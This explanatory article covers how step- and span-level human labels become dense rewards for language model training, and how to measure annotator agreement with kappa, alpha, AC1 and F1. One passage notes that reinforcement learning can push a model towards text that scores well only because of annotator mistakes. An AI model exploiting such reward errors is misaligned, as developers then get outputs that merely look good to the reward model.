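# The reliability of fine-grained human labels used for dense rewards

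## How human marks on steps and spans become rewards

Fine-grained human labels are people's judgements about parts of a text, such as one step of a calculation, a sentence or a few words. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which scores text, and then use the scores to train the language model that writes the text. This method assumes that different people, given the same text and instructions, would mark much the same things.

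### One score or many

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the answer receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm changes the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual reward as response-level, meaning one number for the complete answer. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) expresses this at the token level: the last token gets the whole score and every earlier token gets 0. Researchers call such a reward sparse. A dense reward gives a training signal at many points within the output, for instance after every sentence or step.

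Dense rewards are attractive because they show where an answer went wrong. With a single score, the learning algorithm has to work out which of several hundred tokens caused the penalty, a difficulty known as credit assignment. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, answer financial questions from supplied documents. Unsupported content made up 2.77% of an answer's tokens on average, but when they sampled eight answers to each question, 94.7% of the groups contained at least one answer with such an error. A penalty spread over a whole faulty answer therefore falls mostly on correct text.

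Reward models for mathematics differ in the same way. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution, and developers usually train it on whether the final answer is right. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argue that most model-written solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so labelling another solution as wrong gives a reward model little information, and marking where the error occurs gives it more. Grading by final answer also gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

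The cost is that a program can check a final answer, while a step or a phrase usually needs a reader.

### What annotators mark

Suppose that four pens cost £3 each, a notebook costs £5, and Ana pays for all of them with a £20 note. Asked for her change, a model writes:

1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = £12.
2. With the notebook, the total is 12 + 5 = £18.
3. The change is 20 − 18 = £2.

The total should be £17 and the change £3. The table shows this solution in each format.

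| Format | Marks on the solution |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole output | Wrong |
| A label for every step | Step 1 positive; step 2 negative; step 3 positive or negative, depending on the instructions |
| First-error label | Step 2 |
| Spans with an error type | "£18", incorrect fact; "£2", incorrect fact |
| Token-level targets | −1 on the tokens of "£18" and "£2"; +1 on the tokens of step 1; 0 elsewhere |

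The first-error label comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study of grade-school problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the writer would have to undo it to reach the right solution. The researchers then labelled every step before the mark "correct" and every step from the mark onward "incorrect". This turned annotations of 1,560 solutions into 9,856 step labels, about six per solution. It also means that one annotation error can change several labels. Placing the mark one step late changes one label, but overlooking an error in step 2 of an eight-step solution and marking nothing changes seven.

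Lightman and colleagues asked annotators to label each step positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The paper's main text and appendix describe the neutral label differently. The main text reserves it for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The appendix calls a step neutral if it is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and positive only if it also makes progress towards the solution. A correct line of algebra that makes no progress would be positive by the main text's description and neutral by the appendix's. For most of the dataset, annotators stopped at the first negative step, so in practice the labels mark the first error and separate positive from neutral steps before it. Ana's step 3 would have received no label.

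Annotators choose the boundaries of spans but not of steps. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line, and annotators judged each line. Wu and colleagues had workers read answers to factual questions, together with the Wikipedia passages that should support them, and highlight each error. Each mark records the error type, the first token and the last token. The instructions told workers to keep spans as short as possible, each with one piece of information and one error type. If a phrase was both irrelevant and false, workers were to mark it only as irrelevant. Missing information has no location in the text, so that error type applied to the whole answer.

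Token-level targets usually come from a conversion rule. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the spans in RAGTruth, a dataset of answers with unsupported content marked, and counts a word as unsupported if more than half of its characters fall inside a span. The median span is five tokens long, so including one extra token lengthens a typical span by a fifth. Li and colleagues use markings from a language model instead of people and give each token one of three values. If an answer wrongly states that revenue declined by 11.4%, the tokens of "11.4%" get −1 and the rest of that claim gets 0. Tokens in supported claims get +1.

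### From a span to a reward

In the scheme of Wu and colleagues, a highlighted phrase goes through three conversions before it affects the language model.

The researchers cut each answer into segments. For irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, a segment is a sub-sentence, which ends at a comma, a semicolon or the end of the sentence. For factual errors, it is a full sentence. A segment is labelled "has error" if any marked span of the right type overlaps it. They chose these sizes because workers rarely agreed on exact boundaries but agreed much more often on whether a segment contained an error. Two people who highlight different words in the same segment therefore produce the same training label. The researchers also discarded workers' irrelevance-type spans of fewer than five words, because they thought these carried little information or came from workers being too strict.

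Next, a separate reward model for each error type learns to predict these labels. The models for the two error types that have a location return +1 for each segment they predict to be error-free and −1 otherwise. The model for missing information returns a graded score for the whole answer.

Finally, the scores become rewards for individual tokens. The reward for token *t* is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

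The index *k* runs over the error types and *j* over the segments of the answer *y* to the prompt *x*. *R_k* is the reward model's score for a segment, and *w_k* is the weight of that error type. The indicator equals 1 only when token *t* is *T_j^k*, the last token of the segment, so each segment's reward arrives at its end. The final term, with strength β, penalises the model for drifting from its state before this training.

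The weights were 0.3 for irrelevance, 0.5 for factual errors and 0.3 for missing information. In the paper's example, a model gives a two-sentence answer to a question about boiling water at high altitude. The reward models score the first sentence as relevant but false, so its last token receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second sentence is relevant and true, and it completes the answer, so it receives 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1. A holistic reward would have combined the two into a single score.

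Span boundaries matter far more when every marked token receives the reward. Li and colleagues give each unsupported token −1 and each supported token the number of unsupported tokens divided by the number of supported ones, so the rewards and penalties in an answer sum to zero. With two unsupported tokens and eight supported ones, each supported token gets +0.25. If annotators marked a whole ten-token claim instead of only its two wrong tokens, the total penalty before averaging over tokens would rise from 2 to 10, and eight of the penalised tokens would be correct.

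### From a step to a reward

A PRM reads the problem and the solution so far, and makes a prediction after the last token of each step. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the standard form:

$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big), \qquad \text{loss}_t = -\big[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\big]$$

The model *f* turns the problem *x* and the steps up to *t* into a raw number, which the function σ converts to a probability between 0 and 1. The label *y_t* is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. Ana's step 2 has the label 0, so the loss is about 1.20 if an untrained PRM gives it 0.7 and about 0.11 if the PRM gives it 0.1. Training therefore lowers the score of this step and of others like it.

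Uesato and colleagues define a step's label as whether all the steps so far are correct, which makes Ana's step 3 incorrect. Lambert defines it as whether the step itself is correct, so step 3 could pass, since 20 − 18 is 2. Annotators using different definitions will disagree about every step that is correct in itself but follows an error.

Lightman and colleagues compare whole solutions by multiplying the step probabilities. Scores of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.30 for Ana's three steps give about 0.03, the estimated probability that every step is right. Multiplication slightly disfavours long solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this, and it selected solutions almost as well in their tests.

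Multiplying the step scores again gives one number per solution, which Lightman and colleagues used only to choose the best of many finished attempts. The reward becomes dense when training uses the step scores separately. Uesato and colleagues had the model propose 96 candidates for each next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and trained the model on the solutions built this way. Others use each step's score directly in reinforcement learning.

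Most step labels now come from automatic procedures. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used one, Monte Carlo labelling, which bases a step's label on how often continuations sampled from that step reach the right final answer. Other teams have a language model judge the steps. Both kinds of label are still checked against human ones. Xie and colleagues compared their automatic labels with the human labels in PRM800K. In *PRO-Step* (2026), the researchers annotated 50 model-labelled trajectories themselves and agreed with 84% of the step labels. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would have agreed.

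### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which independent annotators following the same instructions produce the same labels, and validity is how well those labels measure what they are meant to measure.

Disagreement between annotators sets a minimum error rate for their labels, which is why reliability is necessary. Suppose that every step has one correct label, either right or wrong, and that two annotators disagree on 10% of steps. Exactly one of them is mistaken on each of those steps, so their average error rate is 5% plus the share of steps on which both are mistaken. Combining several labels per step can lower the minimum if the mistakes are independent, but with one label per step the mistakes go directly into the training data.

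Perfect agreement reduces the minimum error rate implied by disagreement to zero, but annotators can still all make the same mistake. Comparing their labels cannot reveal these shared mistakes, even with coefficients that correct agreement for chance. Shared mistakes can come from difficult material, as when every annotator accepts a plausible but wrong counting argument, or from the instructions. Wu and colleagues told workers to treat background information as crucial only if a particular human-written reference answer used it. This shared test should help agreement, but it also makes the "irrelevant" label depend partly on what one writer happened to leave out. When the researchers inspected cases where their relevance model's prediction differed from the human label, they found some sentences that workers had marked irrelevant although they gave closely related background.

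Checking validity requires a standard from outside the group of annotators. Lightman and colleagues had researchers mark the acceptable answers to 30 screening questions and admitted only labellers who matched them at least 75% of the time. This comes closer to a test of validity than comparing labellers with one another, but admitted labellers could still differ from the researchers on up to a quarter of the answers, and the researchers' own marks are also human judgements. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a Qwen Team study of rewards for coding agents, argues more generally that tests, rubrics and reward models are all proxies for what a person wanted.

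An annotator reads a unit, either a step fixed by line breaks or a span the annotator chooses, and labels it. If several people label the same unit, researchers must combine their labels into one target. Often only one person does. Wu and colleagues collected a second opinion on 300 of roughly 3,350 answers, and Uesato and colleagues on a fifth of their solutions, so one person's label is the target for most of the data. The reward model learns from these targets and then scores text that no annotator has read. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly, including text that scores well only because an annotator made a mistake.

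## Measuring agreement when the units are fixed

Agreement is easiest to measure when every annotator labels the same list of units, such as the steps of a solution or the sentences of an answer, because researchers can compare the labels unit by unit. When annotators mark their own spans, researchers need other measures, because two people may mark different numbers of spans.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

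Suppose annotators A and B judge the same 1,000 steps. Each marks 60 steps as wrong, including 20 that both mark.

| | B: wrong | B: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| A: right | 40 | 900 | 940 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of units that both annotators labeled the same way, here (20 + 900) / 1,000 = 92%. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement measures, gives two reasons why such percentages are not comparable between studies. First, chance agreement depends on the number of labels. People who choose at random between two equally likely labels agree half the time, and with three they agree a third of the time, so 80% agreement on positive, neutral and negative steps is a better result than 80% on right and wrong. Second, chance agreement depends on how common each label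 is. If 95% of units have the same label, people who label at random in those proportions agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement above chance as a share of the most that was possible above chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}, \qquad A_e = \sum_k p_A(k)\,p_B(k)$$

Here *A_o* is raw agreement, *A_e* is chance agreement, and *p_A(k)* is the share of units to which A gave label *k*. Chance agreement is how often the annotators would agree if each kept their own rate of marking errors but placed the marks at random. In the example, they would both say "wrong" on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 of the steps and both say "right" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836, so *A_e* is 0.8872. Their raw agreement exceeds chance by 0.92 − 0.8872 = 0.0328, out of a possible 1 − 0.8872 = 0.1128, so kappa is 0.0328 / 0.1128, or about 0.29.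 Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

A simpler measure uses only the steps that A or B marked as wrong. It divides twice the number of shared marks by the total number of marks, which gives 2 × 20 / (60 + 60), or about 0.33. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (2025), a guide for medical researchers, recommends this measure, called the proportion of positive agreement, when the condition is rare, because agreement on healthy cases otherwise dominates the total. It is the same as the F1 score used in machine learning, which, as *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) points out, ignores agreed negatives. It doesn't correct for chance, but chance agreement has little effect when errors are rare. If A and B had each marked 60 steps at random, they would have shared 3.6 on average and scored 0.06.

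### More annotators and missing labels

Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to several annotators by looking at pairs. Nørregaard and Derczynski (2022), in *Sparse Probability of Agreement*, write it as

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e}, \qquad \bar P_e = \sum_c p_c^2$$

where *n* annotators label each unit, *n_ic* of them give unit *i* the label *c*, and *p_c* is the share of all labels that are *c*. *P_i* is the share of annotator pairs that agree on the unit, and *P̄* is its average over all units.

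The example extends to a third annotator, C, who also marks 60 steps as wrong, including 20 that A marked and 20 that B marked. All three marked ten of these steps. The annotators therefore agree on 880 steps, ten wrong and 870 right, and each of these scores 1. They split two to one on the other 120, where only one of the three pairs agrees, so each of those scores 1/3. The average is (880 + 40) / 1,000 = 0.92. Since 180 of the 3,000 labels are "wrong", the share of "wrong" labels is again 6%, so chance agreement is still 0.8872 and kappa is still 0.29.

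Fleiss' kappa is not quite a generalisation of Cohen's, because it calculates chance agreement from everyone's labels pooled together, while Cohen's uses each annotator's own rate. The results differ when one annotator is stricter. Suppose A marks 100 of 1,000 steps as "wrong" and B marks 20, all of them among A's 100. Raw agreement is 92% and the pooled share of "wrong" is 6%, so Fleiss' kappa is 0.29. Cohen's chance agreement is slightly lower, at 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.884, so Cohen's kappa is 0.31.

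Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, regard this as a serious fault, since a systematic difference between annotators is evidence of unreliability and should not raise the score. Artstein and Poesio are less critical, arguing that a label deserves more trust when a strict and a lenient annotator agree on it, and that Cohen's kappa reflects this. But they too recommend the pooled version when researchers test agreement on a small sample and then have one person label each remaining item, because researchers then need to know whether a different annotator would have produced the same labels. Most of the human datasets used for dense rewards are labeled this way.

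Krippendorff's alpha also pools the labels, but it counts disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D_o* is the average distance between two labels on the same unit, and *D_e* is the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of unit. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not. A and B disagree on 80 of 1,000 steps, so *D_o* is 0.08. Their pool holds 120 "wrong" and 1,880 "right" labels. Two labels drawn without replacement differ with probability 2 × 120 × 1,880 / (2,000 × 1,999), so *D_e* is about 0.1129. Alpha is 1 − 0.08 / 0.1129 = 0.29. Drawing without replacement corrects for small samples and, for unordered labels, is the only difference from Fleiss' kappa.

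Alpha's practical advantage is that not every annotator has to label every unit. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (2011), Krippendorff works through an example with four annotators and 12 units, in which 7 of the 48 labels are missing, and gets an alpha of 0.743. A unit with only one label is excluded because there is no other label to compare it with, and the remaining units contribute the pairs of labels they have.

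Missing labels distort measured agreement unless their absence is independent of how well people agree on the unit, a condition Nørregaard and Derczynski state for their own measure of raw agreement. Annotation that stops at the first wrong step breaks this condition. If annotator A stops at step 3 and annotator B continues to step 6, steps 4 to 6 have only one label each and drop out, so the comparison covers the easy opening steps and a single disagreement. Filling in the later steps by rule has the opposite effect, because it turns that disagreement into several.

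### Rare errors and the case against kappa

Raw agreement can be higher when an annotator doesn't read the steps. If B were replaced by someone who approved every step without reading it, agreement with A would rise from 92% to 94%, even though the new annotator would find no errors. Kappa would fall to 0, because the agreement expected by chance would also be 94%.

Many researchers think that kappa and alpha understate agreement when one label dominates. Gwet, in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss' Generalized Kappa*, cites cases in which raters agree almost perfectly and kappa is still "unduly low". *PIVOTSBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models understand personal relationships, attributes a low alpha on one of its six dimensions to imbalanced labels and says that the low value need not mean poor reliability. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*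 (2026) reports raw agreement beside both coefficients for the same reason.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* sets out, it is

$$A_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(1-p_k)$$

for *K* labels, which can never exceed 0.5. The reasoning is that annotators do not guess on most units, so chance cannot account for 89% agreement. In the example, *A_e* becomes 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.1128 and AC1 comes to 0.91. Real data show smaller gaps in the same direction. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of personality-disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters scored 0.565 on kappa and 0.757 on AC1 for the same ratings.

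Artstein and Poesio accept the arithmetic behind the objection. With very skewed data, annotators can agree on most units, be right about most of them, and still have a low kappa. Their reply is that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and indiscriminate labelling also produces high agreement when one category is very common. For two annotators who mark errors equally often, they show that

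$$\kappa = \frac{\delta}{\delta+\varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-(\delta+\varepsilon)}$$

where *δ* is the share of units that both call rare and *ε* is half the share on which they disagree. With *δ* = 0.02 and *ε* = 0.04, this is 0.333 − 0.043 = 0.29. The first term is the agreement on wrong steps calculated earlier, and the second is small whenever errors are rare. Kappa under heavy skew is therefore close to a measure of whether annotators find the same errors.

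That is the right thing to measure for step labels, but AC1 measures it badly. If A and B had each placed 60 marks at random, their expected raw agreement would be 88.7% and their AC1 would be about 0.87, compared with 0.91 for the real pair. Kappa would be 0 for the random marks and is 0.29 for the real pair.

The objection does identify a real difficulty in comparing datasets. Suppose that every annotator independently catches 80% of the real errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct steps. Kappa then depends on how many errors there are to find:

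| Steps that are really wrong | Kappa | Share of "wrong" marks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.63 | 98% |
| 5% | 0.52 | 68% |
| 1% | 0.22 | 29% |

A lower kappa on a cleaner set of solutions shows that the labels are worse, but not that the annotators are, since they are equally skilled in all three rows. When real errors are scarcer, false alarms make up more of the marks, so a reward model trained on those marks learns more from annotators' mistakes. Publishing the full two-by-two table lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

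### First-error labels

When annotators mark only the first wrong step, each solution is one unit, and its label is either a position or "no error". The simplest approach treats the positions as unordered categories, so two annotators either match exactly or disagree. This works when only the exact step matters. However, it counts a disagreement between steps 4 and 5 as being as large as one between steps 4 and 12, even though annotators who chose steps 4 and 5 may have found the same mistake and placed it one line apart.

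Alpha can take into account how far apart two marked steps are, because the researcher chooses its distance function. Artstein and Poesio require only that identical labels have a distance of zero, and prefer that the distance be the same in both directions. For step positions, one suitable choice is the squared difference, which Krippendorff uses for numerical data. It gives 1 for steps 4 and 5, and 64 for steps 4 and 12. Another is the absolute difference, which gives 1 and 8 for the same pairs. If the training procedure counts every step from the first error onward as incorrect, the absolute difference is also the number of training labels that would change if one annotator's mark replaced the other's.

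In an invented example, two annotators each mark one step in each of ten 12-step solutions. They agree on eight solutions, marking steps 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. On the other two they disagree, either narrowly (4 against 5, and 11 against 12) or widely (4 against 12, and 5 against 11). The pool of labels is the same in both cases, so only the observed disagreement differs.

| Distance between positions | Alpha, narrow misses | Alpha, wide misses |
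|---|---|---|
| Unordered | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Plain difference | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Squared difference | 0.99 | 0.44 |

The same annotations can thus look excellent or mediocre, depending on the distance used. Hayes and Krippendorff's data show a smaller effect of this kind. Five people rated newspaper articles on a four-point scale, and alpha was 0.48 when the ratings were treated as unordered categories and 0.76 when they were treated as ranks. Hughes (2021) adds in *krippendorffsalpha*, a paper on statistical software, that using unsquared instead of squared differences biases alpha substantially downward as an estimate of reliability on numerical data. Alpha values based on different distances are not interchangeable, and researchers should choose a distance before they see the results.

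Another problem is that pooling labels from long and short solutions inflates alpha. The pooled calculation treats step 12 as a possible label for a six-step solution, which overstates the disagreement expected by chance, *D_e*. Calculating *D_e* among solutions of similar length avoids this.

"No error" has no natural place on the scale of positions. It must not go in as a blank. Alpha skips missing labels, so a solution in which A marked step 4 and B found nothing wrong would have a single label and drop out, and the most serious disagreements would disappear from the result. With unordered categories, "no error" is simply one more category. With distances, there are two defensible choices:

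- Code it as the position after the last step, 13 in a 12-step solution. The plain difference then still counts changed training labels, so overlooking an early error weighs more than overlooking a late one.
- Give it a fixed, large distance from every position. This fits a use in which the main question is whether the solution is sound, since overlooking an error in the final step is then as bad as overlooking one at the start.

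Because the choice affects the result, it is safer to also report kappa on whether the solution contains any error, and alpha on the error's position when both annotators marked one. The second figure alone would overstate agreement because it leaves out every error that only one annotator noticed.

### Intervals when steps come from the same solution

An agreement coefficient is estimated from a sample, and the estimate is imprecise when errors are rare. If all 1,000 steps in the first example were independent, the usual large-sample formula would give a 95% confidence interval for kappa of about 0.18 to 0.40. Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's advice to choose a sample in which each category is common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. At a 6% error rate, the expected number of chance agreements on "wrong" is 3.6 in 1,000 steps, so reaching five takes about 1,400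 steps. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets and found that samples tended to be too small for sound conclusions about agreement.

However, steps are not independent, and Hayes and Krippendorff make independent units a condition of measuring reliability. An annotator who misreads a problem will misjudge several steps of its solution, and a hard solution is hard throughout. If "correct" means that everything so far is correct, the first "incorrect" label also determines every label after it. A thousand steps from 125 eight-step solutions therefore carry less information than a thousand steps from a thousand solutions. In the extreme case, where all eight steps of a solution always received the same pair of labels, there would be only 125 independent units and the interval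 would be 2.8 times as wide, from about −0.03 to 0.61. The true width lies between that and the width for independent steps.

Resampling can find it without a formula. In the bootstrap that Hughes describes, each row of a table holds all the labels for one unit. The program draws as many rows as there are units, with replacement, recalculates alpha, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. To respect the grouping of steps, the rows should be whole solutions:

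1. Draw 125 solutions at random from the 125, allowing repeats, and keep all steps and all annotators' labels in each.
2. Calculate kappa or alpha on the steps in this new set.
3. Repeat several thousand times and sort the results.
4. Take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% as the ends of the 95% interval.

Hughes holds *D_e* fixed at its value in the full data. When errors are rare, it is better to recalculate *D_e* for each resample, since the number of errors in the sample is itself uncertain. If several solutions answer the same problem, it is safer to resample whole problems.

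Bootstrap intervals for alpha depend heavily on what the program resamples. Hughes tested a bootstrap that Krippendorff had recommended and found its intervals far too narrow, with some 95% intervals containing the true value only 74% of the time. For Krippendorff's example of 12 units, where alpha is 0.743, Hughes's own method gives an interval from 0.46 to 1.00. Removing one unit, on which all four annotators chose different labels, raises alpha to 0.86.

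An interval for alpha that excludes zero shows only that agreement is better than chance, which is not enough to justify training on the labels. Hayes and Krippendorff suggest choosing a minimum acceptable alpha and estimating the probability that the true value is below it. For their newspaper ratings, the probability was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for a minimum of 0.80.

### Where the cut-offs come from

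Krippendorff's thresholds are one of two sets that appear in most discussions of agreement. In a 1980 textbook on content analysis, he treated values above 0.8 as reliable and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as good enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio note that the lower limit was "highly tentative and cautious" in the original, and that Krippendorff later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

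Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, proposed the other set. They call agreement poor if kappa is negative and divide the range from 0 to 1 into five equal bands: slight (up to 0.20), fair (up to 0.40), moderate (up to 0.60), substantial (up to 0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80).

Landis and Koch call these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offer them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists classified patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The kappa of 0.29 from the 1,000 steps is "fair" on this scale and far below the lowest value Krippendorff would accept. The same steps' AC1 of 0.91 would be "almost perfect", which is why *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) warns against applying the bands to AC1. *Counting on Consensus* (James,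 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, also notes that such thresholds are not universally accepted.

Both scales are conventions, and neither is based on how much agreement is needed to train a reward model. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 threshold to a remark that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. They call the rule "irrelevant" for training classifiers. In their simulations, a neural network tolerated random labelling errors even at very low kappa, but it learned the errors of annotators who overused one label, in some cases at a kappa above 0.8. Artstein and Poesio answer that labels are not meaningful just because a model can learn from them, and that a reasonable level of agreement is still a basic requirement. The two positions are compatible,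 since low agreement is a reason to distrust what the labels mean even though high agreement does not guarantee that they are safe to train on.

A single coefficient also does not show whether the disagreement is the kind that Reidsma and Carletta found harmful. Alpha is 0.29 both when A and B each mark 40 steps that the other passes and when A marks 100 steps and B marks only 20 of those. In the second case, A and B apply different standards, and if each labels half of the training data, the same kind of step will count as wrong in one half and right in the other.

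## Measuring agreement when annotators draw the spans

Annotators who highlight errors freely have to decide where each unit begins and ends, whereas a numbered list of steps sets those boundaries in advance. Researchers call this decision unitizing. *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* (Krippendorff, 2014) divides the task into three operations, and two annotators can disagree at any of them. They cut the text into segments, select the relevant ones, and assign each of those a category.

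Suppose two annotators, A and B, read the same 20-word answer and look for one type of error. A highlights words 5 to 9, and B highlights words 7 to 14 and 17 to 18. Both highlight words 7 to 9, so their highlights could count as one agreement, a partial agreement or three disagreements. The common measures of agreement give values from 0 to 0.67 for this example.

### Why kappa has no natural unit

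Kappa compares two annotators on a fixed list of units, and calculating it requires the number of units both left unmarked. When annotators label steps, this is the number of steps both approved. There is no such number when annotators draw their own spans, so *Annotation of Emotion Carriers in Personal Narratives* (2020) calls kappa impractical for this kind of annotation. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), a comparison of human and model annotators, rejects kappa for the same reason.

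One could treat every possible span as a unit. A 20-word text contains 210 spans, one for each choice of first and last word. Annotator A marked one of them, annotator B marked two others, and both left the remaining 207 unmarked, so raw agreement is 98.6% even though they have no span in common. Kappa over the 210 spans is just below zero. Neither figure reflects that A and B objected to some of the same words.

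The other option is to treat each word as a unit. Kappa is then easy to calculate, but annotators didn't judge the words one at a time, and the result depends on how much unmarked text surrounds the marked spans.

### F1 on spans and on words

Most researchers avoid the problem with F1, described earlier for steps, which ignores whatever both annotators left alone:

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{N_A + N_B}$$

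*N_A* and *N_B* are the numbers of items each annotator marked, and *M* is the number of matches. The versions differ in what counts as an item and as a match.

Exact-match F1 counts two spans as a match only if they start and end at the same words. A and B have no such pair, so the score is 0. Overlap F1 counts two spans as a match if they share any word. A's span then matches B's first span, and the score is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67. Some researchers set a minimum overlap. If the shared words had to make up at least half of the words the two spans cover together, A and B would score 0 again, because their spans share only three words out of ten.

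Soft F1 gives partial credit for spans that overlap. In the version used in *Annotation of Emotion Carriers in Personal Narratives*, each span's score is the proportion of its words that the other annotator also marked. B marked 60% of the words in A's only span. A marked 3/8 of the words in B's first span and none in the second, an average of 19%. Soft F1 is the harmonic mean of 60% and 19%, which is 0.29.

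Token-level F1 compares the words each annotator marked, regardless of how they are grouped into spans. If annotator A marked five words and annotator B marked ten, with three in common, F1 is 2 × 3 / (5 + 10) = 0.40. *LLMs as Span Annotators* counts characters instead of words, so a long word weighs more than a short one.

F1 compares only two annotators at a time, as Klie and colleagues note. It also does not correct for chance agreement. This hardly matters when errors are rare, but it matters more when the marks cover much of the text. If A had carelessly highlighted all 20 words, token F1 with B would have risen from 0.40 to 0.67, and overlap F1 would have stayed at 0.67.

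### Chance and the unmarked text

Token-level kappa detects the careless annotator. In the original marks, A and B both marked three of the 20 words and both left eight unmarked, so raw agreement is 11/20 = 0.55. A marked a quarter of the words and B marked half, so chance agreement is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.55 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.10. If A had highlighted everything, kappa would be 0.

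However, kappa's model of chance is unrealistic here, because it scatters single words across the text, while people mark continuous stretches. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation*, propose a better model. It keeps the number and length of each annotator's spans and places them at random, with every arrangement equally likely. For A and B, this gives an average overlap of 2.77 words and a chance F1 of 0.37, compared with 0.33 for scattered single words. Whole spans overlap more because they cannot run off the end of the text, so they tend to cover its middle. The observed F1 of 0.40 is barely above chance, and correcting it for chance as kappa does gives 0.05.

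The 20-word example is extreme because one annotator marked half the words. Li, Yuan and colleagues prove that chance agreement becomes negligible in long texts with few marks. If 180 unmarked words followed the same 20, chance F1 would fall to about 0.03, and the plain F1 of 0.40 would need almost no correction.

Token kappa would rise from 0.10 to 0.38 in the longer text, with no change in what A and B marked. Part of this increase is justified, since two people are less likely to mark the same three words by chance in 200 words than in 20. But that holds only if both annotators read the other 180 words and considered marking them. Because kappa depends on length in this way, kappas from short and long answers are not comparable. Raw agreement is more misleading, because it would rise from 55% to 95.5%. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), which reports agreement both per span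 and per character, notes that its character-level scores are somewhat more optimistic because unmarked characters count towards them.

### Krippendorff's unitizing alphas

Krippendorff extended alpha to free spans in several versions, all of which keep the ordinary form, 1 − *D_o* / *D_e*. The 2014 text withdraws an earlier formula after a French research group found that it missed some differences, so anyone who reports a "unitizing alpha" should say which version they used.

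The span-based version, which Krippendorff writes as *Uα*, compares one annotator's spans with the other's. For spans *a* and *b*, the difference is

$$\delta(a,b) = \begin{cases} |a \cup b| - |a \cap b|\,(1-d^2) & \text{if they overlap} \\ 2|a| & \text{if } a \text{ lies wholly in a gap left by the other annotator} \end{cases}$$

The bars denote length. The term *d²* is 0 if the spans have the same type and 1 if they have different types, or a graded distance when the categories are numbers. With matching types, the difference is simply the number of words that only one of the two spans covers. Observed disagreement *D_o* is the average difference over all overlapping pairs and lone spans:

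1. A's span and B's first span cover ten words between them and share three, so their difference is 7.
2. B's second span has no partner. It is two words long, so its difference is 4.
3. The average is (7 + 4) / 2 = 5.5.

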